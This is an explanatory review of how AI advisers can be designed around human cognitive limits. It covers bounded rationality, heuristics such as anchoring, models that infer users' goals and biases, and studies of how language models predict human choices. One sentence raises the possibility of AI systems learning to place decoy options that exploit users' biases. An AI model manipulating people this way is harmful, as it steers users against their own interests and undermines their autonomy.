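# Designing AI Advice Systems for Human Cognitive Limits

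## What limits human judgement, and why an adviser must know

An AI adviser gives recommendations or information to a person, the user, who makes the decision. The user may be a patient with a question about a drug, or the doctor who prescribes it. An adviser needs more than accurate predictions, because its advice affects the decision only through what the user notices, understands and weighs. Economists and psychologists have studied the limits on those abilities since the 1950s, and designers of AI advisers now draw on their work.

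Liu (2025) argues in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* that a correct response can still distort a decision. Suppose a patient asks a conversational system whether a treatment works. The answer opens with a true story of someone who recovered, then accurately reports the clinical trials, which found little benefit. The patient remembers the story, skims the figures and chooses the treatment. Liu uses a hypothetical health case like this one and another about shopping. In the shopping case, a student asks for study resources, and the system accurately describes a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package makes the course look like the sensible middle choice.

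Automation fails differently from advice. An automated system carries out the action itself, so its designers can judge it by the results. With advice, a person stands between the output and the result, and that person can misread a good recommendation or accept a bad one. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes three positions an AI system can take towards a human decision: an object in the world that the person perceives, an assistant that takes part in the person's reasoning, and an observer that models behaviour and gives feedback. A conversational adviser often holds all three at once. Advice can also turn into automation in use. A user who accepts every recommendation unread has in effect automated the decision, while colleagues and clients still assume that somebody is checking, so over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, goes unnoticed.

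### Bounded rationality

An adviser would have little to do for the "economic man" of standard early-1950s economic theory, who knows the relevant options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. According to Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), such a person must attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently and, under the usual rule, multiply each value by its probability and add up the results for every option. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in situations of any complexity. He proposed a theory of choice for an organism with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He named this programme "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

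Simon's main simplification was to replace the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. A person selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, and the strategy later became known as satisficing. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so they can't compare a $16,000 offer with a $25,000 offer that might come later. Simon showed that the seller should ideally set each day's acceptance price equal to the sale price they can expect by holding out and choosing well on later days. Computing that price requires the probability distribution of all future offers, which hardly anyone has, so an ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

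In chess, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Simon found that by looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he could cut the search to fewer than 100 variations in each of two middle-game positions.

Simon's model separates the options that exist from the smaller set a person considers, so an adviser can help simply by adding an option the user had missed. A person who satisfices stops at the first acceptable option, so the order of an adviser's suggestions influences their choice in a way it would not for economic man. Aspiration levels rise when good options come easily and fall when they do not, so an adviser that opens with several mediocre options may lower what the user will settle for.

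### Attention and working memory

Simon observed that part of what we call the environment of a choice may lie "within the skin" of the chooser. One such internal constraint is attention, which selects only some of the available information for processing, so a warning on the screen may never affect the decision. Another is working memory, which holds a small amount of material for a short time while a person reasons with it. Someone comparing four treatments on five features has twenty values to track, and will probably drop some or write them down.

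An experiment with high school students shows what can happen when a calculation exceeds these capacities. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), two groups each had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the low estimates to people completing a few steps from the left and then extrapolating too little.

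Using advice takes some of the same mental capacity that the advice is meant to relieve. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a household agent that is told to "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. The agent could ask which fruit, but many such questions would burden the user, so it infers what it can from the user's habits and asks only when it must. Liu similarly worries that too many safeguards may add to the user's load.

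### Three heuristics and their errors

A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that uses only part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to the way people judge distance by how sharp an object looks. The rule usually works because distant objects look blurred, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, and studied errors to learn which rule a person is using. In this tradition, a cognitive bias is a systematic deviation of judgement from a stated standard, such as probability theory or a measured quantity.

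Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. Participants watched it stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Since they had seen the wheel spin, they had no good reason to treat the number as a hint. An adviser's first figure looks far more like evidence, and it may keep the user's estimate close to it even if the adviser later qualifies it.

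People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman's participants heard lists of well-known men and women and then judged whether each list named more men or more women. The men were more famous on some lists and the women on others. For every list, participants wrongly judged the sex with the more famous names to be more numerous. The patient in the opening case makes a similar mistake if they judge the recovery rate by one memorable recovery.

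Representativeness means judging probability by resemblance. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Some were told the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the group by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Because the sketches were the same in both conditions, the odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, but the answers barely differed. Even for "Dick", whose sketch was written to reveal nothing about his profession, participants answered 50% in both conditions. Without any sketch, they used the group proportions correctly.

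Kahneman and Tversky, who discovered that result, corrected it in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They note that the proportions did have a small, statistically significant effect, and that later experiments found larger ones. They conclude that people underweight base rates, the background frequencies of outcomes, but don't ignore them. People used base rates more when they came after the description and when experimenters encouraged participants to think as statisticians, and an adviser controls both conditions.

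Professional training only partly protects people from errors in judgement. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples. An adviser for doctors or analysts cannot assume that their expertise has removed such errors.

### Gigerenzer's reply

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the most persistent critic of this programme. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) presents one part of his case, disputing the belief that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy. Its main example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The user ranks cues, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, by validity, the share of correct inferences each cue gives when it distinguishes between two objects. The user then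 goes down the ranking, stops at the first cue on which the objects differ, and picks the object that this cue favours, ignoring all remaining cues.

Across 20 studies with tasks from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting many cues. It used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for regression. Before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists had guessed take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

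Regression fitted the known data better and lost on new data. A flexible method adapts to accidents in its sample as well as to real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. For squared errors the trade can be written down:

expected prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias in this statistical sense is the error that remains after averaging predictions over many samples, and variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A simple rule introduces some bias but may reduce the error from variance by more. This is most likely when data are scarce and the outcome is hard to predict. With plentiful data from a stable world, the advantage can vanish, so Gigerenzer and Brighton ask in which environments a given rule works. They call this match between rule and environment ecological rationality.

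Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the idea against Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related doctor visits from search queries until Google closed it in 2015. Their rule predicts that this week's share of visits will equal the most recent official figure. Over the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, it missed by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's system by 0.38. But a two-parameter regression on the same official figure did as well as the rule. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that complex models should be compared with simple benchmarks, but doubts that simplicity itself improves accuracy, and in her title she suggests adaptability as the alternative. The regression result supports her view, since the regression and the rule both used recent official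 data. The test is also weak evidence about current AI models, which are very different from a weighted sum of search terms.

Kahneman's own reservation, in a note Collins quotes in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, is that much of the support for such rules comes from statistical simulations showing that they could work in some real-life situations. The simulations don't show whether people actually follow the rules, which a designer also needs to know to predict a user's mistakes.

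Gigerenzer also disputes the standard of correctness. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* argues that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) develops the point with the Linda problem. Participants read a description suggesting that Linda is a feminist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. Gigerenzer replies that "probable" in ordinary English can also mean plausible, and that in several studies 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the popular answer breaks no rule. When experimenters instead ask how many women in a group fit each description,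 the error rate falls to 20% or less.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that Gigerenzer's philosophical objection applies only to biases involving probabilities of single events, which they counted as two of the twelve in their 1974 article. Gigerenzer counted five of thirteen. Kahneman and Tversky also denied that using frequencies eliminates every bias. They cited an experiment in which participants diagnosed 250 cases with immediate feedback, and one disease was three times as common as the other. When asked afterwards how often each symptom went with the rarer disease, participants answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

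Each side is right about the standard of correctness in different experiments. Gigerenzer's objection is strong against the Linda problem, where the answer depends on what the words mean. It does not apply to the wheel of fortune, because the share of African countries in the United Nations is a fact and the wheel carried no information about it. His complaint that the heuristics are too vague matters more in practice. Representativeness can "explain" why people neglect base rates, but if people gave base rates too much weight, anchoring could "explain" that equally well. Kahneman and Tversky reply that experimenters can measure representativeness directly by asking people to rank outcomes by resemblance. That helps in a laboratory, but an adviser has to anticipate which error a particular user will make, and it cannot do that from the names of the heuristics alone.

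### Correct it, work with it or leave it alone

For a designer, the dispute is about what an adviser should do when it detects that someone is using a heuristic. Correcting the person makes sense where the standard is clear and the heuristic plainly misleads, as with an irrelevant anchor. Liu suggests giving a second estimate, so that the first number does not dominate, and flagging options that are worse than another available option. These proposals come without test results, though the effects they target are well documented.

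An adviser can often help more by fitting its help to the shortcut. A user who satisfices can state what would be good enough, and the adviser can search for options that meet that threshold. A user who neglects base rates may do better if the adviser gives the base rate last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard from a prescription for improving someone's performance. Peano's axioms, its example, define correct arithmetic, but nobody would teach them to a child who adds badly. Similarly, probability theory can set the standard for a judgement without being the best thing to show a user.

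An adviser should leave some rules of thumb alone. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm predicted that past customers would buy again only if they had bought something in the last nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule had an error rate of 23% at the airline, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model, and 17% at the clothing firm, compared with 25% for the model. An adviser that persuaded the managers to use that model instead would have made their forecasts worse.

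Knowledge of these limits can also be used against users. Gulati and colleagues ask whether AI systems could learn to detect decoys for users, and whether they could learn to place them.

### Putting a price on thinking

Resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make near-optimal use of limited mental resources, is a middle position between the two camps. It keeps a standard of good judgement, as Kahneman and Tversky do, but takes into account the time and effort that judgement requires, so a shortcut can be the right method even when it sometimes gives a wrong answer. An early version of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1952 that rational procedures themselves take time and effort. Another statistician, Leonard Savage, gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π who, under strict theory, would have to compute the digit even if the computation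 cost more than the prize.

On this view, anchoring could be a sensible way to save effort: a person starts from a number at hand and adjusts until further adjustment is no longer worthwhile. That account has difficulty explaining the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which paying people for accuracy should have made them adjust more but did not. Simon had a more basic doubt, because he thought people generally do not know how much effort further search would take or what they would gain from it. Fu and Sridharan, who side with Gigerenzer, object that treating bounded rationality as optimisation assumes people know the possible states and outcomes, which they rarely do outside the laboratory.

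Even as a rough guide, the hypothesis changes what a designer looks for. If a user skips an explanation because reading it takes more effort than it seems worth, a longer explanation will make the problem worse, but a shorter or better-timed one may help. The adviser therefore has to begin with a user model, a representation of what this person wants, believes and can take in. It then decides whether to interrupt, chooses advice the person can judge and carry out, and presents it in a form the person can understand with limited attention. Finally, it has to find out how the user used the advice, because a patient who weighed the trials and one who remembered only the story may both click "accept".

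## Modelling a person's limits and inferring them from behaviour

When a patient turns down a treatment that an AI adviser recommends, they may dislike its side effects and need a different treatment, or they may have forgotten how well it did in the trials and need a reminder. The adviser therefore has to work out both what the patient wants and what limits the patient's judgement. It can observe only what the patient does, so it needs a model of how goals and limits combine to produce behaviour before it can infer them.

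### A rule for bounded choice

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, build such a model on a formula that researchers in psychology and machine learning often use:

p(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(κU(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that a person chooses option a. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all options. The default q(a) is the probability that the person would choose the option before thinking about the case at hand, perhaps from habit or because it comes first in a list. The utility U(a) is the option's value to the person. The effort κ (kappa) sets how much utility shifts the person's choices away from the default. At κ = 0 they follow the default exactly, and as κ grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. An option with a default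 of zero is never chosen, however good it is, which fits Simon's point that people choose only among the options they consider.

Suppose a person has two options, and the better one is worth 1 more but has a default probability of 0.1. If the worse option's utility is 0, it scores 0.9 at any level of effort. At κ = 1, the better option scores 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so the person chooses it about 23% of the time. At κ = 3, its score rises to about 2.01, and the person chooses it about 69% of the time.

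Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, with the better option as number 1:

ln(p₁/p₂) = ln(q₁/q₂) + κ(U₁ − U₂)

In the example, the default contributes −2.2 and each unit of effort contributes 1, so the person needs a κ above 2.2 to choose the better option more often than not. An adviser could try to make them think harder, or it could change the default. At κ = 1, raising the better option's default probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the person's chance of choosing it from 23% to 73%, slightly more than tripling their effort would.

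The same formula follows from the assumption that thinking is costly. Suppose a person sets the probabilities p(a) so as to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the average utility of the choice. The second measures how far the choice departs from the default, and 1/κ is the penalty for each unit of departure. The solution is the bounded choice rule. De Peuter and Kaski credit Ortega and Braun, among others, with explaining the rule by the resources needed to process information. Rational inattention, a related model, also puts a penalty on information and lets people choose what to learn.

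### A price for each thought

The bounded choice rule represents all of a person's thinking with a single number, κ, which doesn't show an adviser what the person thought about or why they stopped. A metalevel decision process models both. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, describe it as a series of decisions about what to think about next. At each step the person has a belief about how good the options are. They can perform another mental operation, such as working out one consequence of one option, which makes the belief more accurate but carries a penalty. Or they can stop and take the option that now looks best. Their total reward is the true expected utility of that option minus the penalties for all the thinking.

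Suppose a doctor is choosing between a familiar drug worth 5 to the patient and a new one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Without reading the patient's file, the doctor should choose the new drug, which is worth 6 on average. If the file shows which value applies, a doctor who reads it can choose the better drug each time, for an average of 7.5. Reading the file therefore adds 1.5 on average, before subtracting the time and effort it takes. If that time and effort amount to 2 on the same scale, it is sensible to skip the file, even when the new drug turns out to be worth 2. An adviser that summarises the file in one line, reducing the time and effort to 0.5, makes the information worth reading.

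Thoughts are hard to observe, so psychologists often use a task called Mouselab, in which participants pay for each click that reveals a hidden payoff. Finding the best sequence of clicks takes a lot of computation, so Callaway and colleagues assume a greedy thinker, who values each click as if they had to decide immediately afterwards. Earlier research found that this simpler model explains people's behaviour in Mouselab nearly as well as the optimal one. A greedy thinker stops too early when no single fact could change the choice but two together could, and an adviser designed with this in mind can present the two facts together. Callaway and colleagues used the model to design nudges that make selected thoughts easier.

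### AI-Advised Decision-making

De Peuter and Kaski use the bounded choice rule in a complete method for giving advice, which they call AI-Advised Decision-making. One of their examples is an architect designing a house for a new client. The architect knows how to design houses but cannot write down everything that would make this one good. Because the project is new, the AI adviser has no earlier decisions about it to learn from. It has information about which design changes are possible and what each would do, but not about the architect's goals or biases. The method represents the goals as a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome. The adviser makes suggestions such as "have you considered doing this?" and learns from the architect's responses.

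The method models each response in two stages. The user first picks the best action they can think of, according to the bounded choice rule. They then compare it with the adviser's suggestion and switch with probability

exp(κ₂D) / (1 + exp(κ₂D))

where D is how much better the suggestion looks to the user than their own idea. A user with a mistaken picture of the problem will misjudge D and may reject good advice. De Peuter and Kaski give this comparison its own effort parameter, κ₂, because comparing two actions is easier than searching through all of them. In one of their tests it was ten times as high as κ.

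The person in the earlier example, at κ = 1, found the better option on their own 23% of the time. Suppose κ₂ is 3. If the adviser suggests the better option, the person ends up with it 96% of the time. If it suggests the worse one, they end up with the better option 22% of the time, almost as often as without advice. In this model, advice can help a lot and do very little harm, provided the user can judge it, a property called evaluability.

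This result depends on the generous assumption that the user has no default tendency to accept the adviser's suggestions in the second stage. If the user accepted suggestions 90% of the time by default, a user who had already found the better option would give it up for a worse suggestion 31% of the time, instead of 5%. De Peuter and Kaski recognise that some biases could make users follow bad advice, and note that a designer can add these biases to the user model. Without that addition, the model does not account for automation bias.

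To learn about a user, the adviser keeps a large set of hypothetical users, each with particular goals and biases and a weight for how plausible they are. After every response it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that the hypothetical user would have responded that way, then rescaling them all to sum to 1. Suppose a tourist rejects a museum across town, and the adviser initially gives equal weight to two explanations: the tourist dislikes museums, or they dislike long detours. It then suggests a museum around the corner. Someone who dislikes museums would accept this 10% of the time, and someone who only dislikes long detours would accept it 80% of the time. If the tourist accepts, the odds are 8 to 1 that distance was the problem, a probability of about 89%.

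The nearby museum was a good suggestion partly because the two kinds of tourist would react to it differently. The adviser plans for such reactions by simulating them. It draws a hypothetical user at random, according to the weights, and simulates a suggestion, the user's reaction and the suggestions that might follow. It records how well this user did by their own goals, and then draws another. After many rounds (750,000 in one test), it makes the suggestion with the best average result. It can choose a suggestion that is less useful at the moment if the user's reaction would make later advice much better.

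### What the simulations found

In the first test, users planned a 12-hour day trip by choosing among 100 sights, weighing their interests against admission prices. About half of them had an anchoring bias, which meant they refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with no help and with several kinds of automation, which learned a user's goals and then did some or all of the planning. From 18 interactions onwards, users with advice had better trips than users in any other group. When the adviser could also change the plan itself, users were ahead after only eight interactions, but they could not stop it from making a bad change.

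In the second test, users managed stocks of three products for 50 periods without knowing how much customers would buy. They planned for a single level of demand, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists, rather than considering the whole range of possible demand as a good manager would. Users with advice earned an average total reward of 185.5, compared with 123.7 for users without help. The best method that inferred the user's goals and then automated the decisions earned 165.6. Automation with the user's true goals, which no real system could know, earned 187.6, so advice came close to the best that automation could achieve. Advice requires the user to keep making decisions, however, and automation worked better for users who wanted to make very few themselves.

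The automated method also inferred users' biases, so its lower score does not show that inferring biases is worthwhile. De Peuter and Kaski tested that separately by comparing their adviser with versions that made a fixed assumption about users' biases. In the day-trip test, one version assumed every user had the anchoring bias and another assumed nobody did. The adviser that inferred the bias beat both after 11 interactions. Before that it had no advantage, because users with and without the bias both start with attractive sights nearby. In the stock test, it beat versions that assumed optimism, pessimism or no bias.

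All the users in these tests were simulated, and they behaved according to essentially the same model that the adviser used to interpret them, so the adviser's hypotheses already included the right kind of explanation. For the day trips, De Peuter and Kaski also tuned the range of κ so that users were good enough to benefit from help but still needed it. They did not test what happens when the user model is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a human is unlikely. A real tourist may refuse the distant museum because of a sore knee, which no hypothesis about anchoring or taste would cover.

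### Inferring a poor memory

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) apply the same approach to memory. Their example is a person who looks for a phone in several unlikely places, which seems irrational but may be sensible if the person has forgotten where they last used it. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that users act nearly optimally on what they remember, and that these memories decay at a rate the adviser does not know.

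They tested the idea in a simulated T-shaped maze. A user starts in the corridor, looks at an object in a room at the bottom, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has some probability of disappearing, the decay rate. Users with perfect memory look once and go straight to the correct arm. At a decay rate of 0.4 they look for longer before leaving, and at 0.7 they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. At a rate of 1 they don't look at all, since they would forget immediately, and they turn left or right at random.

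These differences let an adviser estimate a user's decay rate by watching their behaviour. The estimate's average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. The adviser then used the estimate to choose how to help. It mostly left users with good memories alone, and reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, often just before the turn. It told users who forgot almost everything which way to go, because reminders were useless to them.

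Different limits can produce similar behaviour. In one run with a true forgetting rate of 0.4, the adviser could not distinguish between 0.4 and 0.6 until it had more evidence. That evidence was enough because Zhu and colleagues had given the adviser the maze, the user's goal and the correct theory of forgetting, so the rate was the only unknown. The users were also simulated, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour. A user who walks past the room without looking may have no memory, or may not care which arm they reach. An adviser that must also infer the goal needs a way to distinguish these cases.

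### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

More observation cannot solve this problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018). They model a person as having a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns what they want into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

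Someone who always orders tea rather than coffee may be rational, valuing tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and choosing the option with the highest value. They may instead be anti-rational, valuing tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and choosing the option with the lowest value. A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R behave identically in every situation, so observing more choices cannot distinguish them. But an adviser should recommend tea to help the rational agent and coffee to help the anti-rational one.

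The anti-rational tea drinker is implausible, but less extreme versions of the problem are common. A person who keeps smoking may enjoy it and accept the risk, or may want to stop and repeatedly fail. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so the mathematical result is not limited to reversing the reward's sign. An observer could even conclude that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.

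Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual preference for simpler theories does not help choose between explanations of a person's behaviour that fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning a rational agent with reward R into an anti-rational one with reward −R requires only two minus signs, so the two descriptions have almost the same length. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. This explanation is short because any explanation has to contain the person's behaviour, and this one adds almost nothing to it.

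A believable explanation probably has to add a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what participants really wanted would have to state the size of the error for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated, and they argue for this but do not prove it. Their simplicity results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But the result about R and −R holds for any language that can easily express a minus sign.

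The ambiguity would not matter for prediction alone, because either set of preferences gives the same forecast of behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, calls such sets "prediction-identical". But an adviser recommends what would be good for the user, so it has to know which preferences the user actually holds.

### Assumptions that help, and the cost of wrong ones

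De Peuter and Kaski's adviser avoids the problem because its designers made some choices before it observed anything. In the bounded choice rule, κU(a) stays the same if both κ and U change sign, so the rule contains a simple form of the ambiguity between R and −R. Requiring κ to be positive removes this ambiguity by assuming that people are more likely to choose an option when it is better for them, other things being equal. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they concern what counts as a mistake, which no observation of behaviour can establish.

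Even with a positive κ, an adviser that treats all mistakes as random noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference. It would infer that a user who forgets the gym every Monday wants to miss it. Some researchers therefore add specific biases from psychology to the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate the bias and the person's goals together. This works better when the bias and the goals affect behaviour differently, as in the example of the near and far museums.

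Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks with known goals. If a person is playing chess to win, their losing moves show how they plan, and an adviser can apply that knowledge to a task where it does not know the goal. It must assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks. Resource rationality is another possible assumption, and Zhu and colleagues rely on a version of it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it can settle the general question. They think it is extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that its evolutionary version would confuse human goals with evolution's.

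The most obvious remedy is to ask the user. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that an adviser could use. But their judgements about themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed the values people reported, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some switched sides after hearing an argument. What the user says is strong evidence about the goal, but an adviser should be prepared for the user's answer to change.

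A wrong user model can lead to bad advice as well as inaccurate forecasts. If an adviser assumes that every tourist dislikes detours, it has reason to hold back distant sights that half of them would have enjoyed. If it assumes that nobody does, it suggests distant sights to people who won't make the detour, and may mistake their refusals for a lack of interest. More observation can make this worse, because the adviser becomes more certain of its best explanation even when all its explanations are wrong. De Peuter and Kaski saw a mild version of this in their simulations of day-trip planning. Late in the planning, every method was confident but substantially wrong about users' goals, because none of the hypothetical users it considered quite matched the simulated one. Advice did less damage than automatic changes to the plan, because users could ignore bad suggestions.

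### Language models expect people to be rational

Conversational advisers run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. Few contain an explicit user model of this kind, so their assumptions about people are implicit. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a person would choose in thousands of problems with two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They then compared the predictions with real choices by at least 15 people for each problem.

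When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of taking the option with the higher expected value, or average payoff. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Reasoning step by step made the predictions more accurate, but also too rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what humans did.

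In a second task, the models inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 decisions between sets of sweets by how strongly each showed a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Earlier psychological research explains this agreement, because it found that people also interpret others' choices as if they were rational, although their own often aren't. A user may therefore find the adviser's conclusions about them natural, even when they are wrong. If someone takes an expensive loan because they misread the fee, the adviser may conclude that they value something about that loan, and so might a friend. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so their study cannot show whether the models overestimate human rationality more than people do.

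### Newer models

Those models are old, but several studies from 2026 suggest that the bias towards rational answers persists in stronger ones, at least in tasks with a formula for the right answer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins (2026)*, models imitated specific individuals. One task was to predict a series of random events in which one outcome was more common. The best strategy is always to predict the common outcome, which every model did, compared with only 30% of people. The study also included an anchoring question about the number of African countries, much like Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. The anchor had almost no effect on the models because they usually gave the correct number, 54, and one did so in 99.95% of cases. An advice system that modelled its users this way would fail to predict that opening with an irrelevant figure could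 skew their judgement.

A more capable model can be worse at predicting people's biased choices. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings (2026)* tested whether models could predict these choices, including how they changed when people had more to keep in mind. GPT-4.1 did best overall. GPT-5, the newer model, did worst and often predicted the opposite of what extra mental load did to people, although this last finding was only marginally significant.

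Models' own choices, as distinct from their predictions about people, show the same tendency. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models (2026)*, GPT-5.2 preferred a gamble to a sure amount 99.2% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and 2.6% of the time when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 83.5% and 10.8%. *Mind the (DH) Gap! (2026)* found that a simple formula describes the risky choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, while people are far less consistent about losses than about gains. These results matter when a designer tests an adviser with a language model in place of users, because the model will make choices that real users would not.

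Language models can also behave less rationally than people, in the economist's sense. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone, and economists would call it rational for a purely selfish player to contribute nothing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games (2026)* reports that people's contributions fell over time, while those of language models stayed level or rose. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines (2026)*, which surveys such comparisons, reports that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people in some games and closer to the theoretical solution in others.

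The broadest comparison shows that a model can also misjudge people for reasons other than being more rational than they are. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning about topics such as physical events, other people's thoughts and blame. On experiments with text, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. One half of the human participants could account for 93% of the variation in the other half, after a standard statistical correction. Wu and colleagues argue that superior reasoning does not explain the gap. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy scores, people averaged 79% and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be chance, and the model resembled people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But they chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as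 possible, which leaves little room for a model to be more rational, so the finding does not contradict the results on gambles and anchoring.

Careful instructions can correct some of these errors. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation (2026)* tested instructions that first describe the situation in which people made their decisions and then guide the model's reasoning through it. With both steps, every model tested reproduced the human results in all three studies. GPT-5 and other strong reasoning models often needed only the first step. Designers can therefore partly change the models' assumption that people are rational. But predicting a particular user's next mistake is harder than reproducing three known results, and the designer of an advice system cannot describe every situation in advance.

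### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on what people do. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from psychological experiments. The data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Centaur predicted these participants' behaviour better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. It also did better than its base model on tasks outside its training data, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026).

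*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with recent general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting people's behaviour in economic games and their responses to personality surveys. It measured how well each model predicted individuals and how well its predictions matched the spread of responses across a population. The general-purpose models predicted responses that were too similar across people. The leading ones reproduced between 53% and 70% of the variation in human responses, measured by standard deviation, while Centaur reproduced 93%. Of the 20 models compared, Centaur ranked second at matching populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals.

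An adviser that relies on a general-purpose model may therefore treat unusual users as average ones. One that relies on Centaur may reflect realistically how varied people are without identifying which kind of person it is advising. Even the best predictions of individuals were weak. Given all of a person's other answers to a personality survey, Claude Opus 5 predicted the missing answer correctly 49% of the time, and no model did better. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on a wider mix of human behaviour, the models' match to populations improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task (2026)* found that language models differ from people in choosing what to learn, and Centaur was among the models it tested.

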